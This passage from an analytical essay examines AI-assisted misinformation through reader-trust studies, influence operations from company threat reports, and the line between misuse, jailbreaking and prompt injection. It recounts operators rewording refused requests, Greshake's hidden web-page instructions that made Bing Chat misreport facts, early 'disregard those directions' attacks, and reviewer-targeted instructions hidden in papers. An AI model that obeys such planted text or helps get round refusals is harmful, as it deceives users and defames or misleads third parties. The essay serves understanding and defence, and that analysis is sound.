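A reader who opened the sources behind an answer might notice that a claim rested on one odd page. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center measured how often people open such sources. They recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of their visits to those pages.

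People also clicked on an ordinary search result less often when the page had a summary (8% of visits, against 15% without one), and they were more likely to end their browsing session afterwards (26% against 16%). These differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the type of query and each person's habits. The data are observational, so they do not establish that the summaries caused the differences. Chapekis and colleagues also collected the search pages in April, after the visits, and counted only the first three sources in each summary. Some readers who didn't click may have ignored the summary rather than believed it.

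People check more when they have a task to complete. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and three of those answers were wrong. Participants could consult any source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. 82 participants opened at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 opened none during the whole task. Some of those 63 consulted another AI tool, but 28% of all participants opened no other source. Whether participants checked depended far more on the individual than on the question or on whether the chatbot was right.

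The participants who did check rarely used the chatbot's links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened. Avoiding those links may be the better habit when a claim has been planted, because the chatbot's link leads to the planted page, which repeats the claim. A reader has to find a different source to discover the error.

Consulting another source does not guarantee an accurate answer. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who visited more ordinary websites were not more accurate. The questions were hard to check because the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results. People who tended to consult other AI tools scored higher, but if a claim has been planted, a second assistant might retrieve the same page as the first. Zhang and colleagues found that search agents return to the same few user-written pages for many different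 questions on a topic.

Some answers give the reader no source to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers 3,481 medical questions for which Google produced an AI Overview, and 327 of those summaries, about 9%, cited no source. Summaries were less likely to cite sources when the question was longer, more complex or riskier.

### Whether readers accept wrong answers

Li and Aral ran a randomised experiment on trust with 4,927 people, a representative sample of US adults. Participants saw answers to nine search questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, taken from Google's AI Overviews, but Li and Aral presented it to some as AI-generated and to others as ordinary search results. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was.

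On average, people trusted the text less when they thought an AI had produced it. Adding references raised their trust again, and broken or invented references raised it as much as valid ones. By topic, the increase was significant for inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six. An assistant that repeats a planted page can offer a better reference than an invented one, because the link works and the page supports the answer.

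The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring belief in a falsehood than a trust rating does. In it, 308 US adults answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from an AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation, some included links to sources, and some had both. Participants could open the links but were told not to do their own searches.

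| What Theta's response contained | Participants who gave Theta's answer when it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The last row is closest to what a search assistant produces. Given an explanation and sources, participants followed Theta almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

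The experimenters chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a small pilot could answer unaided. More than half would therefore have been wrong without Theta, so Theta can account for at most about 27 percentage points of the 76.9%. That effect is real but much smaller than the full figure, which shows how much it can matter to account for people who would have been misled anyway. The result might also differ for questions that most people already answer correctly.

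Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Opening one helped when Theta was wrong. Participants who had done so answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had not. But the links led to real, mostly accurate pages that often contradicted Theta, whereas a planted page would support it.

The appearance of the answer mattered too, as the third premise requires. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, gave population figures that came to about half of the continent's total. Participants still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

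### What the persuasion experiments add

A person who repeats an assistant's answer in a quiz may not believe it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the University of Oxford and two other universities, measured changes of opinion directly. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

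The AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points more than the control conversation did in the first two experiments. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, champion-level debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence.

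Much of the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to writing messages at human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Across all types of persuader, the average number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion, and the number of accurate claims correlated less closely.

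The finding most relevant to planted claims is that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign some people to hear more falsehoods than others, so these are only correlations, but they suggest that people seldom notice when a claim is inaccurate.

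The experiments do not show that planted text misleads people. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, and no third party had altered what it read. The conversations were about policy opinions and lasted a median of 14 minutes, while a search assistant gives one answer to a factual question and is not instructed to change anyone's mind. The participants were also paid volunteers. The 14 points therefore cannot be used as the chance of belief in the chain.

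The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. This fading hardly matters for a false claim about a footbridge, which a walker acts on the same day, but it matters a great deal for a campaign to change political opinions, which might depend on people seeing the claim repeatedly.

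### Do readers discount what a chatbot says?

A sceptic could reply that people know chatbots make mistakes and adjust for it, which would keep the chance of belief low. Li and Aral's result for AI labels supports this, since participants trusted identical text less when they thought an AI had written it. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 31 of the 199 participants volunteered that they distrusted chatbots by default, while 19 said they trusted them.

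The label seems to reduce trust only weakly, however. When Li and Aral analysed the nine topics separately, the label significantly reduced trust only for inflation. Its average effect on trust was also the only result whose significance changed when they checked their findings against random reassignments of the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

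Readers also have to know that they are reading a chatbot's answer. Li and Aral told the readers in their study, but Google's summaries appear on an ordinary search page, and Xu and colleagues warn that many of the more than two billion people who see them may not realise that an AI wrote them. The references under a summary have the opposite effect on trust from the label.

People who depart from an AI's answer are not always being cautious, either. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues found surprisingly many cases in which people moved away from the AI's position, and often they had misread which side the AI was on.

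General doubt doesn't help readers tell false answers from true ones either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong, and they were slightly less accurate overall. Readers who doubted everything an assistant told them would reject the planted claim about the footbridge, but they would also disregard a correct warning that the bridge was closed.

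Discounting therefore lowers one factor in the chain, the chance that readers believe the claim, but not to near zero. If it cut that chance from 25% to 15% in the invented case, 1,800 people would still believe the claim. The responses to Theta suggest that the chance can be much higher than that on unfamiliar subjects, where readers have little knowledge of their own to compare with the answer.

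### Who would have been misled anyway

The fifth premise has the least evidence. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to research products with either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on a language model. When the tool's information was reliable, the two groups chose about equally well. When the information was wrong, people relied on it too much. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on medical questions with a similar result. Participants who had an AI's answers did better if they also searched the web, but they remained less accurate than people who had no AI.

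Ordinary search carries a misinformation risk too. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments in which searching online to evaluate a false or misleading news article made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. Some of the people misled by a planted page through an assistant would have found the page themselves and believed it.

These experiments compare assistants with search in general, and the errors in them came from the models or the experimenters. A direct test of the fifth premise would give two groups the same question and the same planted page. One group would get the page through a list of search results and the other through an assistant's answer, and the test would count the false beliefs in each group. The assistant might lead to fewer false beliefs by filtering out a page that many readers would have believed, or to more by restating a clumsy page in fluent prose,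 next to accurate information from better sources.

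## Ordinary misuse: when the user wants the false output

In this kind of ordinary misuse, the user wants the false output and knows it is false. For example, a resident might ask a model for a notice announcing that a closed footbridge has reopened. The user still has to get the output to an audience, so neighbours will see the notice only if the resident posts it where they will look.

Some users openly acknowledge that the output they want is false. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Bangladesh who used a program to request invented Bengali-language news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories favoured the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Claude produced at least 300 of these stories. The operator then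 had to turn them into audio and video and reach rural viewers on YouTube, Facebook and TikTok.

In other cases, the falsehood is about who is speaking. A Kenyan operator had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments. Any one of those tweets could express an honest opinion, but together they mislead readers about how many people hold it.

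OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users in Russia who had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong authors. A fact-checker who checked only the claims in those articles might have found little wrong.

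### When a user needs a jailbreak

Users who want false output need jailbreaking only when the model would otherwise refuse. Ye and colleagues tested a technical method, forged reasoning, but the operators in Anthropic's cases mostly just changed their wording. One operator ran a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. When Claude identified a fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

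Users who reword a refused request don't always get the output they first wanted. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The resulting text was still propaganda but presumably less dangerous to the people the operator had wanted to name.

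Many requests give the model no reason to refuse. If a user asks for a translation of an article, the model may be unable to tell whether the article is false or where it will appear. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people using fake accounts who had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for spreadsheets. The Kenyan operator used the same method to promote shops' brands and to praise the minister. A model that refused every such request would be useless to translators and advertisers.

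A user can also take a refused request elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, that the operators ran on their own machines, where no outside company could refuse a request or close an account.

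### What operators have used models for

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. The scale runs from Category One, where the material stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. The table lists five of the companies' cases.

| Operation | What the model did | Reach | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
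| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles in about 20 languages | Little observable engagement | Two | Anthropic |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts | Matching videos on several channels, no sign of a wider audience | Three | Anthropic |
| Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X | Translated and wrote posts and comments | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | Three | OpenAI |
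| Defence of an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Wrote and translated articles, wrote comments on them | Under ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some articles on regional news sites | Four | OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, briefings and posts | Daily FM broadcasts, no audience figure | Four | Anthropic |

A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. The Argentine operation got a Four because news sites published some of its articles, although its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet amplify the material and gave it a Three. The scale also doesn't measure how many people believed what they saw.

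The French network shows how much text one account can produce. It published at least 8,913 articles under the names of invented journalists, and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. About 70 matching accounts on X promoted the articles and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them, but almost nobody outside the network seems to have engaged with them.

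The Rybar tweets come closer to an experiment. A user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. The comparison is informal because the tweets differed in wording and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. Other factors may also have contributed, since the most-viewed tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed but its account had only about 700 times as many followers. But the same prompt produced both tweets, so the ease of generating text cannot by itself explain why one did so much better.

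The influence operation that OpenAI has rated highest so far relied heavily on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russian campaign was the first operation that OpenAI had placed in Category Five, because there was evidence that it had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but that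 much of the center's published material seemed to be original research by its employees.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes influence operators using Google's tools to do research, draft text and adapt it to local audiences. The group had not found the resulting material in circulation and had seen no breakthrough in what such campaigns could do.

### What the companies cannot see

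These cases are a poor sample of ordinary misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it found and says they are not typical. A company can investigate only users of its own models, so an operation that runs an open model on its own computers may never appear in anyone's report. The reports also leave out careful users whom the company fails to catch.

The reach figures are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic can watch an operator prepare material but has to rely on public sources and other companies to track it after publication. Anthropic also closed several operations before they had built an audience. Their low reach may be a result of the early bans, so it is weak evidence of what the operators could have achieved in another year.

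Operators' own figures, by contrast, tend to overstate their influence. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, a figure Anthropic could not verify. The Iranian operators' internal reports seemed to inflate their results through misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The Russian operators in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for. People who sell influence have a reason to exaggerate it, while AI companies have a reason to say they catch misuse before it does much harm.

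### Why cheap false text may change little

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that people were overestimating the effect of generative AI on misinformation. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful, but most people saw few of them, and those who saw many tended to seek them out. Better-written falsehoods would add little, because anyone who wanted a convincing one could already make it. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would do much, since there was only weak evidence that it persuades people and the messages would still have to reach their targets.

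Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, similarly argued that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is distributing the material, and that the cost of making it never held campaigns back. They later reviewed 78 cases of AI-generated political media from elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

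For ordinary misuse, the calculation of harm is shorter than the one for a planted page:

people misled = people who see the text × chance of belief − people misled anyway

Writing more false text increases the harm only if it reaches new readers or makes existing readers more likely to believe the claim. Suppose a resident posts a false notice that a footbridge is open, on a page that 40 neighbours read. If the resident has an assistant write 50 versions and posts them all, the same 40 people see them. The repetition might make some of them surer that the bridge is open, but so many notices might make others suspicious.

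The French network fits this argument well, with thousands of articles and hardly any readers. So does the difference between the two Rybar tweets.

### Where cheap text can still help

Some operators already have an audience. Anthropic found people using Claude to edit and write for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT, and judged that it helped one employee produce far more than they could have alone. Across all Anthropic's cases, the widest genuine reach came through state media. An organisation that already has listeners may be limited more by how much it can produce than by how many people it can reach. However, a radio station would fill its airtime even without a model. If Claude only replaced writers the station would otherwise have paid, it saved money without misleading more people.

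Good text can also help an operator reach a news outlet's existing readers. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to refine articles and write emails pitching them to editors, and about a dozen real outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 pieces under seven false names. In an earlier case, a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia generated long articles that African news sites published, many of them under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found 53 articles credited to Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but no credible evidence that he exists. Fluent, professional prose presumably helped the articles get past editors.

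This is the best reply in the threat reports to the sceptics, because it shows that production and distribution are not separate problems. It is harder to say how much difference the models made, because people invented journalists before language models existed and there is no count of readers for either case.

Models can also do some of the routine work of distribution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a firm selling influence that had Claude decide when its automated accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts. This saves staff time, but people are still unlikely to notice accounts without followers.

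Personalised persuasion requires a conversation with each person, which is expensive with human persuaders but could be cheaper with a language model. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were about 80% higher than with a human debater. Without that information, its advantage was not statistically significant.

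Tailoring may make less difference to single messages. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to individual readers, and found them no more persuasive on average than its untailored messages. Simon and colleagues' doubts about personalisation therefore seem more justified for posts and advertisements than for conversations. However, the participants in all of these experiments had agreed to take part, as had those in the later experiments on conversation by Hackenburg and colleagues.

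Language models can make each conversation cheap, but outside an experiment the operator still has to find people willing to talk. One operation, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, did this by impersonating a real activist. Its operator had Claude read about 8,400 of the man's Telegram posts to copy his style and then hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. A dating scam aimed at Indonesian men, which OpenAI described in February 2026, used paid advertisements to bring its targets to a chatbot posing as a receptionist.

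### When the audience has already asked

The sceptics were mainly concerned with falsehoods that someone has to put in front of readers, whereas a retrieved falsehood reaches a reader who has asked a question. When the walker asks whether the footbridge is open, the assistant delivers the answer from the planted page. The stranger who planted it needs no followers or friendly editor, and can mislead the walker even if the walker has no appetite for false news.

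This removes much of the argument about demand, but only for questions that people ask. It weakens the argument about distribution less, because an assistant still has to retrieve the stranger's page, which could be as hard as winning followers when the subject is well covered. Retrieval could be much easier on a subject that few reliable pages cover, but fewer people will ask about it. Search engines were sending people with questions to false pages long before assistants existed, so this weakness in the sceptics' argument is partly old.

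The amount of text matters more here than on the neighbourhood page. Fifty notices about one bridge reach the same 40 neighbours, but fifty pages about different bridges can each match a different question, and some may be the only recent page on their subject. Making text easier to produce could therefore increase the number of people misled, even if no single page had many readers.

The French network's operators were partly seeking this kind of reach, since they designed the articles to raise their sites' search rankings. Anthropic based its Category Two rating on observable engagement, such as social media activity. That measure would have missed any case where an assistant retrieved one of the 8,913 articles and repeated its claims. Estimates of the reach of the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites, have the same problem. The French network clearly failed to attract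 its own readers, but its claims may have reached other people through assistants' answers.

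## How prompt injection differs from misuse and jailbreaking

In ordinary misuse, the model does what its user wants, while a prompt injection makes it act against the wishes of its user or developer. Many people also use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Security specialists and standards bodies disagree about how to distinguish the two, partly because the first prompt injections came from users.

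### The first demonstrations

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a series of experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. He told GPT-3 to translate some text from English into French, but the text contained an instruction to disregard those directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 produced the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain a trick of this kind.

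The software developer Simon Willison named the technique, and *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) collects his blog posts about it since 2022. He noticed that developers were building applications on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, much as careless programmers build database commands that are open to SQL injection. He hoped for a remedy like the one for SQL injection, with separate inputs for instructions and data. By April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models.

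Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, says that the company Preamble was probably the first to discover the weakness but did not initially publicise it.

On September 15, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet about remote work. People used prompt injection to make it repeat nonsense, reveal its instructions and threaten the president. One user had it announce that a US senator was the Zodiac Killer, an unidentified murderer from the 1960s. The company's account had therefore published a false statement about a real person on a stranger's orders. The statement probably misled few people, because anyone could read the orders in the tweet the bot was answering.

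### Greshake and colleagues move the attacker out of the conversation

In these early cases, the attacker typed the instructions straight into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that once applications began to read web pages and emails, an attacker could instead leave instructions in a document and wait for someone else's assistant to read it. They called this indirect prompt injection.

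Greshake and colleagues' main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar, where it read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions into invisible comments in web pages on their own computers, opened the pages and asked Bing Chat questions. This let them test a real product without putting anything on the public web.

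Several of the tests concerned false or slanted answers:

- They instructed Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly, without specifying the errors, and it did.
- They instructed it to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. It denied this and misreported an article to match, although it summarised the same article correctly when there was no planted instruction.
- They instructed it not to use *The New York Times* as a source. When they asked for US news, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary.
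- They gave it a description of a conservative or liberal person and told it to agree with that person. Its answers then leaned the same way on political topics that the instructions had not mentioned.

When the researchers asked Bing Chat about *The New York Times*, it replied that the newspaper had lost its credibility. It searched for support and cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verified badge, which had nothing to do with credibility. The planted text had set only a goal. The model found the supposed evidence itself, and a reader who checked the citation would have found a real article from a real publisher.

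Greshake and colleagues also noted that a search assistant's large audience would help an attacker to spread disinformation as well as to write it.

These demonstrations show what was possible with one product in 2023, but not how often such attacks would work. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates, though they said the instructions often worked on the first attempt. Some answers were so obviously false that few people would have believed them. The researchers had opened the poisoned pages themselves, while an outside attacker would have to rely on an assistant to retrieve them. Most newer models also resist crude commands better, judging by Ye and colleagues' tests.

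People confuse injection with jailbreaking because one attack can involve both. Jailbreaking means overcoming the model's training to refuse, while indirect injection refers to how the text reaches the model. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. Greshake and colleagues also used jailbreaking language to get the wrong summaries.

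### Three ways to draw the line

#### Willison's test

By March 2024, so many people were calling jailbreaking "prompt injection" that Willison doubted he could still correct them, but he tried. In his usage, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text, such as the developer's prompt, to untrusted text from somewhere else. He uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety filters built into the model itself.

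His reasons were practical. He thought the most common result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and the worst was the model helping its user commit a crime. The damage from an injection depends on what the application can do. An assistant that reads and sends email might forward confidential sales figures because an incoming message contained an instruction to do so. A filter trained on jailbreaks could easily miss that message, because forwarding sales figures is a normal request when it comes from the mailbox's owner.

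Willison admitted that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Developers put many safety rules into the system prompt, so a user who talks a chatbot out of those rules has both overridden trusted text and defeated a safety measure. His test also does not distinguish planted instructions from planted claims, because an assistant joins a stranger's page to its prompt whether the page gives orders or merely states that a footbridge is open. The test would distinguish them only if it also required the untrusted text to contain an instruction.

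Willison also wrote that the risk is limited if an application has no confidential data and cannot take actions. In that case, someone might make a translation program talk like a pirate but would do no real harm. This understates the risk of misinformation. A search assistant with no private data and no ability to send email can still tell a walker that a closed bridge is open. Willison himself had said in a 2023 talk that a web page could turn a chatbot against its user and cause very real damage.

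#### The broad usage

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly. In its current list of risks to applications built on language models, published on August 3, OWASP (2026) again ranks prompt injection first. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI systems, OWASP defines prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Direct injection comes from the user or someone with the user's access, while indirect injection comes from outside material that the user neither wrote nor saw. Jailbreaking is a type of direct injection that aims to break the model's safety rules.

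The 2025 edition also treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security says that MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does the same. However, ATLAS also gives jailbreaking its own entry.

The broad usage suits a checklist because a developer can look under one heading for every kind of input that might make an application misbehave, without first working out who sent it or why. But it also makes the name much less informative. Pillar Security complains that some vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without saying whether they mean jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or a combination.

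OWASP's definition of prompt injection doesn't require an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that the input can come from a legitimate user. Read literally, the definition could also cover a planted claim, or the hiking club's outdated page about the footbridge, since no developer intends an assistant to give false directions. OWASP has separate entries for poisoned data and for misinformation, which it defines as false or misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a decision. A planted instruction about the bridge would therefore be a prompt injection that results in misinformation.

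The distinction matters when people count incidents. For the 2026 edition of its top ten, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, while misinformation would have been near the top. OWASP attributes injection's low rank to companies fighting it so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible but difficult to check. Some injections may also appear in the data as misinformation, because a person who reports a false answer may never see the page that caused it.

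#### Who carries out the attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides attacks by who carries them out. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST puts jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's own user. It reserves "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by third parties who control something the system reads, and notes that the victim is often the user.

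NIST's division is the most useful of the three for judging misinformation, because it usually shows whether the reader of an answer knows that someone has manipulated it. It is less useful for identifying whose rules the attacker broke. A customer who overrides a shop's instructions and a user who defeats the model's safety training both count as direct attackers, even though the shop can change its instructions but not the model's training. The division is also hard to apply when a user unknowingly gives the model text that a stranger wrote.

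### Misuse, direct injection and indirect injection compared

The table treats jailbreaking as one method of ordinary misuse. "Direct injection" means that a user's own message overrides the developer's instructions.

| | Ordinary misuse | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the hostile text? | The user | The user | A third party |
| Who is deceived? | People who later read the output | Often nobody, but sometimes people who trust the application's owner | The user, and anyone the user passes the answer to |
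| Whose authority does the attacker borrow? | Nobody's, since users may make their own requests | The developer's | The user's or the developer's |
| Does the user consent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can detect it? | The company that runs the model, from requests and account activity | The developer, from the conversation | Whoever runs the assistant, from the retrieved text; the user only by finding the instruction in the source |
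| What can refusal training do? | Block openly harmful requests, though users may reword them or use a jailbreak | Little, if the output breaks only the developer's rules | Little, if the output would be harmless at the user's own request |

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down requests for harmful content. "The footbridge is open" is not harmful, and on most days it is true. To resist the stranger's instruction, the assistant must separately learn to recognise that the stranger has no right to give it orders.

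Some planted instructions do call for something suspicious. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that attacks on ChatGPT are mostly attempts to make it send secrets from a conversation to an outsider. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, these attacks fail because ChatGPT's safety training makes it refuse. An instruction to alter one sentence in an answer contains much less that ChatGPT has been trained to recognise as suspicious.

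### The confused deputy

David C's comparison of language models to a confused deputy draws on an older idea. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users had no permission to change those records, but they could tell the compiler where to save some of its output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

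Hardy called this program a confused deputy. It served both the company that let it write to the directory and the user who chose the file name. It used the company's permission to write the file for the user, without checking whether the user had the right to change it.

An email assistant that obeys an incoming message makes the same error, since it can open the owner's mailbox and the sender can't. Search assistants fit the pattern less obviously, because the stranger who writes about the footbridge doesn't need access to any file. But the stranger has no way to speak to the walker as the assistant. The walker asked the assistant for help and might have ignored an anonymous page, so the stranger exploits whatever trust the walker places in the assistant's answers.

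In ordinary misuse, the assistant is working for the person it is supposed to work for, so there is no confused deputy. The resident who wants a false notice is entitled to ask an assistant for text, so checking who gave the instruction would not stop the notice, though it would stop the email attack. The resident could also write the notice without help.

An assistant that repeats a false claim planted on a web page is still trying to answer the walker's question, but with bad evidence, so it isn't a confused deputy either.

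### Cases that do not fit neatly

#### The customer and the shop's chatbot

Suppose a developer instructs a shop's chatbot to quote catalogue prices. A customer tells it to ignore those instructions and announce that everything is half price, and it does. Willison and OWASP would both call this prompt injection, because the customer's text has overridden the developer's. It isn't jailbreaking in the narrow sense, because model makers don't train their models to refuse to announce sales.

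Direct injection is mainly the developer's problem until the output reaches someone who did not see how the user obtained it. The customer knows that the discount is invented, so a private reply misinforms nobody. That changes if the customer shows other shoppers a screenshot or persuades staff to honour the price. It also changes if the chatbot answers in public, as the recruitment startup's bot did, because other people may take its reply for a company statement.

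#### The poisoned document that a user pastes in

Greshake and colleagues describe "user-driven injections", in which the attacker gets the user to enter the instructions. In one version, a website adds an instruction to any text a visitor copies, and the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT without rereading it. In another, the attacker dares people to try an amusing prompt in a language they can't read.

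This is direct injection if classified by how the text arrived, because the instruction is in the user's own message, but indirect if classified by who wrote it. Classifying it by author is more useful here. The user did not write the instruction, did not agree to it and may be the person it deceives, so all the consequences are those of indirect injection.

How the instruction reaches the model still matters for preventing the attack. When a user pastes in text containing an instruction, the application labels the whole message as the user's. A model that gives user messages more weight than web pages will therefore give the pasted instruction more weight than the same instruction on a web page. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that quoted text has no authority, but the model must infer where the quotation begins.

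#### The instruction that nobody planted

In June 2024, a developer built a chatbot that answered questions using the documentation for one of Willison's programs. When the developer asked it about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a witty gerbil. The documentation didn't cover that topic, so the search had returned the closest match, a command telling a model to pretend to be a gerbil, which some old release notes had included as an example.

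Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection. Nobody had attacked anything, and his sample command was harmless where he had put it. An odd answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone acted maliciously. A page of advice about writing prompts, for example, could steer an assistant even if the page's author never considered that an assistant might read it.

#### Hidden instructions to reviewers

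In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI systems in 17 research papers. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries and had not yet been peer reviewed. The instructions, in white or very small type, were to review the paper favourably or not to mention its weaknesses.

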